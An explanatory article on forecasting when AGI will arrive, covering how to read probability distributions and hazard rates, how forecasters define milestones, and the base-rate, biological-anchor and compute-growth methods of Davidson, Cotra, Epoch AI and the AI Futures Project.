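# Forecasting when AGI will arrive and when it will show in the economy

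## What a timeline forecast says and which event it is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AGI or a similar milestone will be reached. For each future year, it gives the probability that the milestone will have been reached by then. AI researchers, forecasting groups and AI companies publish timelines, and governments and investors increasingly use them to plan.

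Forecasts of human-level AI predate the current technology. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted under human direction, describes how forecasts shifted over five years from mid-century towards the near term in expert surveys, prediction markets and models that extrapolate computing power. It also finds that much of the apparent disagreement between forecasters arises because they are forecasting different events. Readers therefore need to know which event a published date refers to and which distribution it came from.

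### Reading one distribution

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the scenario as AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. In January 2026 the group charted his probability distribution for when "top-expert-dominating AI" will arrive, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*). Kokotajlo has since changed his dates, but the chart is still a useful example because the distribution has a typical shape.

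Cumulative probability is the chance that the event has happened by a given date. Kokotajlo put it at 27% for the end of 2028. A percentile is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches a given percentage. His 10th percentile fell in 2027, his 50th (the median) in December 2030, and his 90th some time after 2050. The span from the 10th to the 90th percentile is an 80% interval. His covers more than two decades and still leaves a one in five chance that the true date lies outside it.

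Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year, was 2028, but his forecast gave only slightly more than a 25% chance that the event would happen by the end of that year. The mode can be this early because an event that has not happened yet cannot happen in the past but could still be a century away, so the probability is concentrated in the near years and declines slowly afterwards. In December 2025 his colleague Eli Lifland gave an even more lopsided forecast for the full automation of coding at an AI company. His median was mid-2032, with a 10th percentile five years earlier, in mid-2027, and a 90th percentile more than fifty years later, in 2085. The tail, meaning the probability on very late dates such as those after 2100, depends heavily on judgement. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, Lifland's model put the 90th percentile at 2062, and he moved it to 2085 himself.

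The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. For a period of *n* years, the average yearly hazard rate *h* is the solution to (1 − *h*)ⁿ = *r*, where *r* is the probability that the event has still not happened at the end of the period, divided by the same probability at the start. The table shows hazard rates calculated from the percentages in Kokotajlo's distribution, which is divided into periods at the ends of US presidential terms.

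| Period | Chance that the event falls in it | Cumulative probability at its end | Average hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | about 10% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% | about 15% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% | about 10% |
| After January 2037, or never | 24% | | about 6% or less, up to 2050 |

In the second row, for example, the chance of no event falls from 72% to 37%. The ratio is 0.51 and its fourth root is about 0.85, so the yearly hazard rate is about 15%.

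The rate climbs and then drops, which can be reasonable. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the inputs to AI progress, above all computing power, to grow more slowly than they do now, because chip production, investment and energy all have limits. If the milestone has not arrived during the years of fast growth, each later year adds less new input and so has a lower chance of reaching it.

Hazard rates also explain why a forecaster's median can move without a change of mind. Suppose the event has not happened by January 2029. The 28% probability assigned to earlier dates is ruled out, and the remaining 72% becomes the whole distribution. The new median is the date at which the original cumulative probability reached 28 + 36 = 64%, which is early in 2033. Kokotajlo's median would then be about two years later, and the only new evidence would be that the event had not happened by January 2029.

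Newspaper coverage of the AI Futures Project shows how reducing a forecast to one year can mislead. After the project released a new model at the end of 2025, *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and several other papers carried similar stories. Lifland and colleagues complain that these papers compared unlike numbers. The scenario's 2027 date was Kokotajlo's mode. The later date was the new model's output with every parameter set to its median value, which can differ a good deal from the median over many runs with randomly drawn parameters. The parameters were also Lifland's, not Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's forecast did move later, but by less than the headlines implied. Between April 2025 and January 2026, his median went from 2028 to December 2030 and his mode from 2027 to 2028.

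### Capability, deployment and economic effect

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three targets that forecasters tend to treat as one: technical capability, operational deployment and societal transformation. For questions about the economy, societal transformation means a measurable change in output, employment or growth.

Software shows the difference between capability, deployment and economic effect. A capability exists once some AI system can do the work to a stated standard, which a laboratory can establish with a test. Deployment means that people use the system in paid work. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue in early February 2026, nine months after its release. That figure is good evidence of deployment but weak evidence of an economic effect, because a firm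 can pay for a coding agent and still ship no more software than before. Finding the effect would require looking at what the firm produces, and then at whether enough firms produce more for the increase to appear in national statistics.

The deployment lag is the time between a capability first existing and its wide use in paid work. Because of this lag, the date a capability arrives is usually too early as an estimate of when it will affect the economy. However, some economic effects can come before the capability that most forecasts name, because AI that falls well short of AGI can raise output by working alongside people.

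### The events that forecasters name

Most published timelines concern one of a handful of events.

| Event | What has to be true | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Whether anyone uses them |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could fully take over every occupation | Whether employers let them |
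| 99% of fully remote jobs automatable | AI could replace the people in 99% of today's fully remote jobs | Physical work, adoption, the last 1% |
| Automated coder | An AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Choosing what to research, all other occupations, all other firms |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Physical work, cost, adoption |
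| Transformative AI | AI's effects on the world are comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution | Which tasks AI can do |
| Growth above a set rate | World output grows by more than, say, 15% in a year | What caused the growth, and any benefit that output figures miss |

Five of these seven events describe capabilities and two describe effects. None is a deployment event in the full sense. Forecasters say a lot about when AI could do the work but fairly little about when it will be doing it.

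AI researchers answering a 2023 survey gave a median of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. Sources differ on whether the second event includes deployment. Sarma and colleagues write that it requires economic deployment as well as capability, but Kokotajlo and colleagues give the survey's event as "all human occupations becoming fully automatable", and an occupation can be automatable while it still employs only people. If deployment is not included, the definitions cannot account for the 69-year gap, since machines that outdo people at every task could presumably do every job. Some of the gap would then come from how respondents reacted to the wording.

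A precise numerical threshold can make the forecast date depend on jobs that have little bearing on how far AI has changed the world. If the threshold is "99% of fully remote jobs", the forecaster has to guess how hard the last few jobs are to automate, including those that people keep for reasons of legal responsibility or because clients want a human relationship.

The automated coder has the opposite problem. It is close to an important milestone, the point at which AI does all the programming in AI research, but it is defined by a choice that no company will ever face. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that observation couldn't settle a dispute about whether it had been reached, and that there are many stages between a company for which losing its engineers would be a catastrophe and one that has already let them go. Another reader made a similar complaint about the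 word "virtually" in the definition of top-expert-dominating AI, comparing it to forecasting when spaceships will go "almost" at the speed of light. Someone apparently on the team replied about the automated coder, granting its weaknesses but saying that the alternatives had all seemed worse. A third reader had proposed using the point at which a company's spending on AI reaches a set fraction of its payroll. An accountant could check that, although spending also depends on the price of AI and on how freely a company can borrow.

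The definition of transformative AI doesn't list tasks. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament on existential risk, notes that HLMI requires AI to outperform people at all tasks, whereas transformative AI could come from systems that complement people at some of them. Transformative AI could therefore arrive before HLMI, or long after it if adoption is slow. Historians might not judge until decades later whether AI's impact was "comparable to the Industrial Revolution", so some forecasters prefer a growth rate, which statisticians publish every year. The tournament's organisers, for instance, asked about annual growth in world output above 15% before 2100. However, a rebound from a severe global slump could in principle produce such a year even if AI contributed nothing.

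### Dates that differ without a disagreement

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median date for the automated coder had moved to mid-2028. Two months later the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, in which its standing panel of AI experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. The dates are about 22 years apart, but one person could believe both because they are for different events.

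Kokotajlo's date concerns one kind of work inside one company. The panel's event requires a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, in all sectors, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. More than half the panel must also agree that AGI exists. The panel's 2050 date is conditional on this happening before 2100, so a panellist who gives some weight to later dates would have an unconditional median later than 2050. Someone could accept both forecasts if they expect AI to master programming by 2028 and then take two decades to work through law, medicine and management, with their private data and unwritten rules.

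The same April update moved Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI about a year and a half earlier, to around mid-2029. That milestone is close enough to the panel's AGI to show that he and the panel really disagree about how quickly skill in coding spreads to everything else. Sarma and colleagues conclude that, across the field, people with similar training who look at the same data and use the same definitions still come to very different conclusions. Comparing forecasts of the same event removes the false disagreements and shows what the real ones are about.

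### Writing down an event that someone can judge

Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. A writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the claim too loose to check, restated it so that events could prove it true or false, and then gave it a chance of about 6%. Anyone who wants to be held to a forecast can do the same work in advance:

- Say which stage the event belongs to: a system exists in a laboratory, customers can buy it, firms rely on it, or statistics show its effect.
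- Fix the tasks, the share of them that AI must do, and the human standard. The Forecasting Research Institute uses professionals' performance in 2025, so that the bar does not rise as people get better with AI's help.
- State whether the AI must also be cheaper than the person, and whether it may have human help.
- Write down the conditions. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that their earlier forecasts left unclear whether they allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some of the team had assumed one thing while their documentation implied another. Their forecasts since August 2026 assume that AI goes as fast as is technically feasible.
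- Name the judge, the evidence that the judge will use, and the date on which the judge will decide. A vote of a fixed panel will do where no statistic exists.
- Give at least the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the probability that the event comes after 2100 or never, and the day on which you made the forecast.

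## Estimating from base rates alone

A forecaster can make a first estimate of an event's probability from how long people have been trying to bring it about and how often comparable efforts succeed. Forecasters call this an outside view because it uses no knowledge of how the technology works. Davidson (2021) took this approach to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He then asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since received only yearly reports on the inputs to AI research and the news that nobody had built AGI yet.

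### Laplace's rule of succession

The starting point is a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to find the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Suppose that each year of AI research has the same unknown probability *p* of producing AGI, and that at the outset every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so after *n* failures each value of *p* has a weight proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of success in the next year is the average of *p* under those weights:

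∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)) ÷ 1/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 2)

Davidson starts the count in 1956, the year AI is usually said to have been founded as a field at Dartmouth College, which gives 64 failures by 2020. The chance of success in the following year is then 1/66, and the chance of failure is 65/66. If AGI doesn't arrive that year, the chance of failure in the next is 66/67, and so on up to 80/81 for the sixteenth year. Multiplying these fractions cancels everything except 65/81, or 80%. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

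Davidson thinks this is too high, because in 1956, with no failures yet, the rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Nobody should have been that confident about such an ambitious project. The answer also depends on the length of the period counted as one trial. Using two-year periods instead of single years lowers the ten-year figure to 83%, and using months raises it to 99%.

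### Starting from a lower probability

Davidson's remedy is to choose the probability of success in the first year, which he calls the first-trial probability, and write it as 1/*N*. It is as if *N* trials took place before 1956 and one succeeded. After *n* real failures, there have been *N* + *n* trials with one success, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*). Laplace's rule is the case *N* = 2.

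The chance of failure in the next year is (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*). Multiplying this out over *m* years leaves (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1), by the same cancelling as before. Subtracting that from one gives the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years:

*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Davidson's central choice is *N* = 300. For 2020 to 2036, the formula gives a chance of 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 4.2%. If the forecast instead starts in January 2026, after 69 failures, the chance of AGI by the end of 2100 is 75/443, or about 17%, and the median arrival date is in the 2390s.

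The tail is this long because the hazard rate starts low and falls very slowly. The yearly chance was 1/300 in 1956, is 1/369 in 2026 and would be 1/443 in 2100. Kokotajlo's distribution for a similar milestone implied about 10% a year from 2026 to 2029, nearly forty times the 2026 rate here.

The formula gives the following results for other first-trial probabilities.

| First-trial probability | Chance within 100 years, as seen in 1956 | Chance by 2036, given none by 2020 | Chance by 2100, given none by 2025 |
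|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% | 52% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 39% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 9% | 31% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4% | 17% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.5% | 7% |
| 1/3000 | 3% | 0.5% | 2% |

The table shows that seventy years of failure are a weaker reason to expect more failure than sceptics often claim. If AGI already looked hard in 1956, with a yearly chance of 1/300, those failures are unsurprising and lower the chance only to about 1/370. Someone who gives AGI a chance of about 1% by 2036 because of this record is mostly relying on a belief that in 1956 AGI already looked likely to take a thousand years or more.

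The other settings matter less. Davidson also varied how quickly failures lower the yearly chance, and within the range he finds reasonable, the 4.2% falls no lower than 3.6%. Starting the count in 2000, roughly when a large project could first afford the computing power of a human brain, raises the 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, cuts it to 0.2%, but this counts a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year now. Weighting each year by the technological progress made in it gives 3.1%.

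### Where the 1 in 300 comes from

To choose *N*, Davidson looked at reference classes, meaning groups of past or present cases that resemble AGI in some respect. He used four.

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** Davidson considers this the most informative class. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because a list of successes leaves out the failures, his conservative estimate is a 25% chance within 100 years, which gives 1/300. His optimistic estimate is 1/50.
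- **High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020.** If there are ten of these, a high first-trial probability for each would predict a stream of world-changing inventions. Davidson expects fewer than one every twenty years, and takes 1/100 as an upper bound.
- **Developments that transformed work and society.** He assumes that there have been two in history and that their likelihood follows the pace of technological progress. AGI in particular must be less likely than any such development at all, so its first-trial probability should be below 1/130.
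- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** An open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in a given year. The data here are the best of the four, but Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

He combined these by judgement and chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He calls all the arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. In the table, a factor of three, from 1/300 to 1/100, roughly doubles the chance of AGI by 2036.

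### Counting research and computing power

A calendar year is an odd unit of effort when the field keeps growing, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI to date. He used a percentage because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the work required. If a trial were one researcher-year, nearly all the chance of success in a fast-growing field would fall within a couple of decades.

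Davidson set the first-trial probability in the new unit by assuming that the 1/300 suited a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. The number of AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year, so each calendar year of AI research counts as about two and a half trials. The 64 years of failure become roughly 160 trials and the 16 years to 2036 become roughly 40, so the chance is about 40/(300 + 160 + 40 − 1), or 8%, which matches his published figure. The additional failures lower each future trial's chance of success, but this is outweighed by the larger number of future trials.

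Davidson's third unit was a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power ever used to develop one AI system. To convert between computing power and research, he used data from image recognition, where better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given result 44-fold in seven years. That is about five and a half halvings while total research effort roughly doubled, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power. This gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the most expensive training run by then cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. After including estimates of the computation that brains and evolution use, he put his central figure for this unit at 15%.

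Davidson then gave each of the three units an initial weight of 30% and assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. Because AGI had not been built by 2020, he shifted weight from versions of the model in which it was likely by then to versions in which it was not.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

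Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, reviewed published forecasts and lists this one with a 10th percentile of 2044 and a median after 2100.

Counting inputs instead of calendar years doubles the chance of AGI by 2036, from 4% to 8%, but hardly changes the chance by 2100. The calendar-year formula gives an 18% chance between 2020 and 2100. The change by 2100 is small partly because Davidson's central projection assumes that after 2036, growth in the number of researchers drops from 11% to 4% a year and spending on the largest training run stops rising at $1 billion. A forecaster who expects investment to keep growing for longer would get a higher figure for 2100 using the same method.

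### The evidence that base rates leave out

The main objection is that none of this takes into account what AI can do. Davidson lists the omission among his framework's weaknesses and grants that for some people it is the most important evidence. Leaving it out can lead to odd results. In 2021, for readers who thought the systems of the time were clearly more than five years from AGI, he recalculated his forecast assuming no AGI by 2025. The probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%. Those five years have now passed without AGI, so the person in isolation should consider AGI by 2036 less likely than in 2021. Yet over the same period AI went from GPT-3, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, to coding agents that bring in billions of dollars a year. The 4.6% rests on Davidson's old guesses about the growth of research and computing power, and faster growth would raise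 it. But even the higher figure would reflect only the inputs to AI research and would leave out the capabilities of the resulting systems.

Two forecasters who use the same base rates can reach very different estimates if one of them claims to know how many breakthroughs are still missing. Davidson tried a version in which AGI needs several independent breakthroughs and nobody knows how many remain. With the chance of success in the first 100 years held at 25%, the probability of AGI by 2036 rose slightly, from 4.2% to 5.4% with two breakthroughs and 6.9% with a hundred. But if the forecaster knows that three independent breakthroughs are still missing after 64 years of attempts at each, the 20% estimate from Laplace's rule falls to 0.8%.

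The judgements behind the 1/300 are also too coarse to reflect a change in the definition of AGI. A somewhat easier milestone would belong to the same reference classes and so get roughly the same date, whereas small changes in wording move other forecasts by decades.

A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, went further and called the result "useless" because AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson's report answers the first objection by treating the trials as a convenience. A forecaster can instead choose a distribution over the total effort that AGI will take, for instance by giving it a 25% chance within the first century. But Davidson has only the reference classes to justify choosing 25% rather than 5% or 60%.

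A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's post introducing the work on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed another outside view, based on the number of people interested in when AGI will arrive. If that number grows exponentially until AGI is built, about half of everyone who ever asks the question will ask it during the last doubling, so anyone asking now should expect AGI fairly soon. The argument assumes that the person asking is a random draw from that group and that the group keeps growing until AGI arrives, and neither assumption is obviously safer than a first-trial probability of 1/300.

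Davidson defends his estimate as a prior, the probability to hold before looking at the details, and says anyone with further evidence should update it. Suppose a forecaster starts from the 4.6% and judges that today's AI systems are ten times as likely to exist in a world where AGI comes by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. The odds rise from about 1:21 to about 1:2, a probability of roughly one third. A forecaster who started at 1% would end at about 9% on the same evidence. So the low prior alone doesn't justify dismissing a short timeline, but it does show how strong the evidence for one has to be. Growth in computing power is already in the prior, so treating it as new evidence would count it twice.

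### How much weight forecasters give it

Around 2022, Epoch AI asked its staff how likely each of five explicit models was to be essentially right in its assumptions and method. Davidson's model received 0.28 of the total weight, the most for any outside view. It came second overall to biological anchors, which use brains and evolution to estimate how much computing power AGI needs and received 0.50. The staff disagreed widely, with one giving Davidson's model half of the weight and another giving it 0.08. Epoch AI also reports that Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record in contests, moved its AGI forecasts much earlier after September 2022, in large part because its members shifted from outside views towards models of how AI is progressing.

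In *AI Timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who was chief executive of Open Philanthropy when it published Davidson's report, put the report under "burden of proof" and the expert surveys and biological anchors under "probability estimates". He concluded from the report that transformative AI arriving soon shouldn't be too surprising, because AI research had a short history and fast-growing investment. His own probability for transformative AI by 2100 was about two thirds, more than three times Davidson's central figure for AGI.

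## Estimating how much computing power AGI needs

Davidson's base rates count each 1% rise in computing power as another attempt at AGI, but they don't include an estimate of how much computing power AGI needs. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the amount for transformative AI (TAI) in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She asked when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one AI model whose many copies would together amount to transformative AI. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described transformative AI as AI that would make the economy grow ten times faster than it does today, doubling about every two and a half years.

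Forecasters measure the computation needed to train a model in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, and training GPT-3 took about 10²³ of them. Cotra estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, and then worked out when anyone could pay for them.

### From brains to a training requirement

Cotra's central estimate for the human brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She allowed a transformative model ten times as much, since engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. Her main formula for training is:

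training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *D*

*F* is the 10¹⁶ FLOP that the model performs per "subjective second", the time it needs to take in as much data as a person does in one second. *H* is the effective horizon length, roughly how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. *D* is the number of data points, which grows with the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers. For a brain-sized network, Cotra used about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and a median of 22 trillion data points.

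If the model gets useful feedback every second, the formula gives about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If each data point is a project lasting a year, or 3 × 10⁷ seconds, it gives about 7 × 10³⁶. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and split the estimate into three versions. She then added three anchors based on other biological quantities. The table shows her weights, with the medians from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual guide to the report.

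| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about 1,000 times the computation of a brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with long horizons | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
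| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | | 10% |

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight because AI learns from far more data than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text. The anchor also implied a fair chance that a transformative model would cost no more to train than AlphaStar, a 2019 system that played the video game StarCraft II and took about $1 million to train. Companies would have paid far more than that for such a model, and none had built one. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon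 anchor's.

She tested the genome anchor in a similar way. If the genome set the amount of training, a mouse-like system that could learn new video games would cost only about $2 million to train. Researchers had tried to build such systems and failed.

### From a requirement to a date

Cotra projected three trends to find out when each amount would become affordable:

- **Algorithms.** The FLOP needed for a given result halve every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
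- **Hardware.** The price of computation halves every two and a half years and levels off after falling a million-fold.
- **Spending.** The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. The cost doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If algorithms also become twice as efficient every two and a half years, these trends together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year. Cotra's $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. The medium-horizon median is about 75 million times that, and five years of better algorithms reduce the gap to about 19 million times. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would close it in about 19 years, and the cap on spending adds a year or two, putting the date in the mid-2040s.

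Doing this across every anchor's whole range and applying the weights gives a cumulative probability for each year. It reaches 10% in 2031, 47% by 2050, 50% in 2052 and 78% by 2100. Of the remaining 22%, 10 points are the "none of these" case, which Cotra counted as no transformative AI this century. The other 12 come from requirements that are still too expensive in 2100, such as much of the evolution anchor's range. As Epoch AI notes, Cotra thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and too low for late ones, because researchers would by then have found other routes.

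Cotra gave "none of these" a probability of 10%, but wrote that 25% would also be defensible. Using 25% and scaling down the weights on the other anchors to match lowers the probability by 2100 from 78% to 65% and moves the median from 2052 to about 2064. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* keeps her training requirements but bases hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress on predictions from the tournament on existential risk by superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. This moves the median further, to about 2090.

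### Cotra's revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

The most important reason was that she lowered the bar for what the AI had to do. In 2020 she had pictured AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought AI that could automate most AI research would be enough. If building an AI scientist would otherwise take another ten years, AI systems that sped up the work tenfold would cut that to one year. Coding also seemed easier to learn from quick feedback than science in general, so she gave more weight to short horizons, including a new anchor for language models scaled up to roughly the size of a brain.

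She also shortened her timelines because she expected profitable AI to attract more investment in research than her trend lines allowed for, and because progress in deep learning had not stalled. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 too, by nearly a factor of ten, which is equivalent to about two and a half years of growth at her projected rate. She has published no comparable revision since, though Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, guesses that her timelines are now even shorter.

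A reader of Cotra's 2022 update noticed that the forecast probability rose by almost 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, then by only 1 point a year through the 2040s. Cotra answered that spending on training was booming from a low base and could not keep rising at that rate. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the same explanation for the later fall in his hazard rate.

### How fast the inputs have grown

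Effective compute for AI has grown much faster than Cotra projected. Astral Codex Ten cites a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared her assumptions with Epoch AI's data. He found that effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while she had forecast 3.6-fold. Computing power grew 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms contributed a further factor of 3.0. Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, but she had expected algorithms to improve only 1.3-fold a year.

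That assumption caused most of the error. Growing by eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) takes about 14 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 8 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra had based her estimate on the image-recognition study that Davidson also used, but assumed slower progress than the study found. She said at the time that she had spent less effort on this input than on any other. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between an easy task, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and a hard one.

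The threefold figure is uncertain. Analysts infer it by comparing models of different ages and sizes. If the laboratories with the most computing power also have the best algorithms, some of the gain from better algorithms looks like a gain from computing power, and the estimate is too low. If laboratories with less computing power have the better algorithms, the estimate is too high. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, may be an example of the second case. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says it seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months, using less training compute.

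### Two successors from 2023

Davidson's takeoff model keeps the idea of a training requirement but replaces the fixed trend lines with growth in effective compute that depends on what AI can already do. As AI becomes more useful, investors put more money into chips and software research, and AI takes over a growing share of the tasks in that research. The model also estimates the "takeoff", the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the feedback from AI's abilities to compute growth moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and Crox got 2030 when he put Epoch AI's growth rates into the same model.

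That 2030 date agrees with many current forecasts, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The date depends on both the growth rates, which Crox updated, and the training requirement, which nobody has measured.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach bases its estimate on scaling laws instead of the brain. These laws describe how a language model's prediction errors shrink as its training compute grows. The smaller the gap between the model's predictions and real human writing, the more text a perfect judge must read to tell the two apart. Suppose the gap gives the judge 0.01 units of evidence per token (a word or part of one), measured on a natural-log scale. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes ln 100, or 4.6 units, so the judge needs 460 tokens, about a page. If the gap shrinks to 0.001, the judge needs 4,600 tokens, the length of a short research paper. A model that can pass for a human author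 over a whole paper can presumably do the work of writing one. The compute at which scaling laws predict this is then an upper bound on what the job requires, since AI might do it without imitating people so closely.

This method avoids guesses about neurons, but the forecaster still has to choose a length of text, which plays much the same role as Cotra's horizon. That choice strongly affects the estimate. If each tenfold increase in compute narrows the gap by 30% (an illustrative rate), a text ten times as long requires more than six additional orders of magnitude of compute. The method also extends scaling laws far beyond the models that researchers fitted them to.

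### Why the probability comes early and the tail is long

Computing power for training cannot keep growing 3.6-fold a year for long. If hardware gets 1.3 times cheaper each year, as Cotra assumed, the other factor of 2.7 has to come from higher spending and longer training runs. Starting from her figure of $1 billion in 2025, and with the length of runs held fixed, the largest run would cost about $20 billion in 2028 and $140 billion in 2030. Within another year it would pass 1% of American GDP, roughly $300 billion. Longer runs would not help much, because later runs with cheaper chips and better algorithms overtake one that lasts for years. Limited supplies of chips and electricity could force a slowdown sooner, and very profitable AI could delay it. In 2022 Cotra expected the slowdown in the 2040s or 2050s, with spending in the tens of billions of dollars, but at the recent rate spending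 would reach that level before 2030.

An illustrative calculation shows what such a slowdown does to a forecast. Suppose that AGI needs 10³³ effective FLOP, give or take three orders of magnitude (one standard deviation of a normal distribution on the log scale). Effective compute is 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. It grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2030, slightly faster than the measured rate, and by 0.4 a year afterwards. The probability that compute *C* is enough is then:

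P = Φ((log₁₀ *C* − 33) / 3)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In 2030, log₁₀ *C* is 32.7, so P = Φ(−0.1), or 46%.

| Year | Effective FLOP | Probability of AGI by then | Added in that year | Probability if 20% is set aside for "no amount is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 × 10³⁰ | 18% | 9 points | 15% |
| 2029 | 3 × 10³¹ | 31% | 12 points | 25% |
| 2030 | 5 × 10³² | 46% | 15 points | 37% |
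| 2031 | 1.3 × 10³³ | 51% | 5 points | 41% |
| 2035 | 5 × 10³⁴ | 71% | 5 points | 57% |
| 2040 | 5 × 10³⁶ | 89% | 3 points | 71% |
| 2050 | 5 × 10⁴⁰ | 99% | under 1 point | 80% |

The probability added each year falls from 15 percentage points to 5 in 2031 because compute crosses a third as much of the range each year, although what AGI requires hasn't changed. The slowdown moves the 90th percentile from 2033 to 2040. The curves in real forecasts flatten more gradually because nobody knows when the slowdown will come, as another reader pointed out to Cotra.

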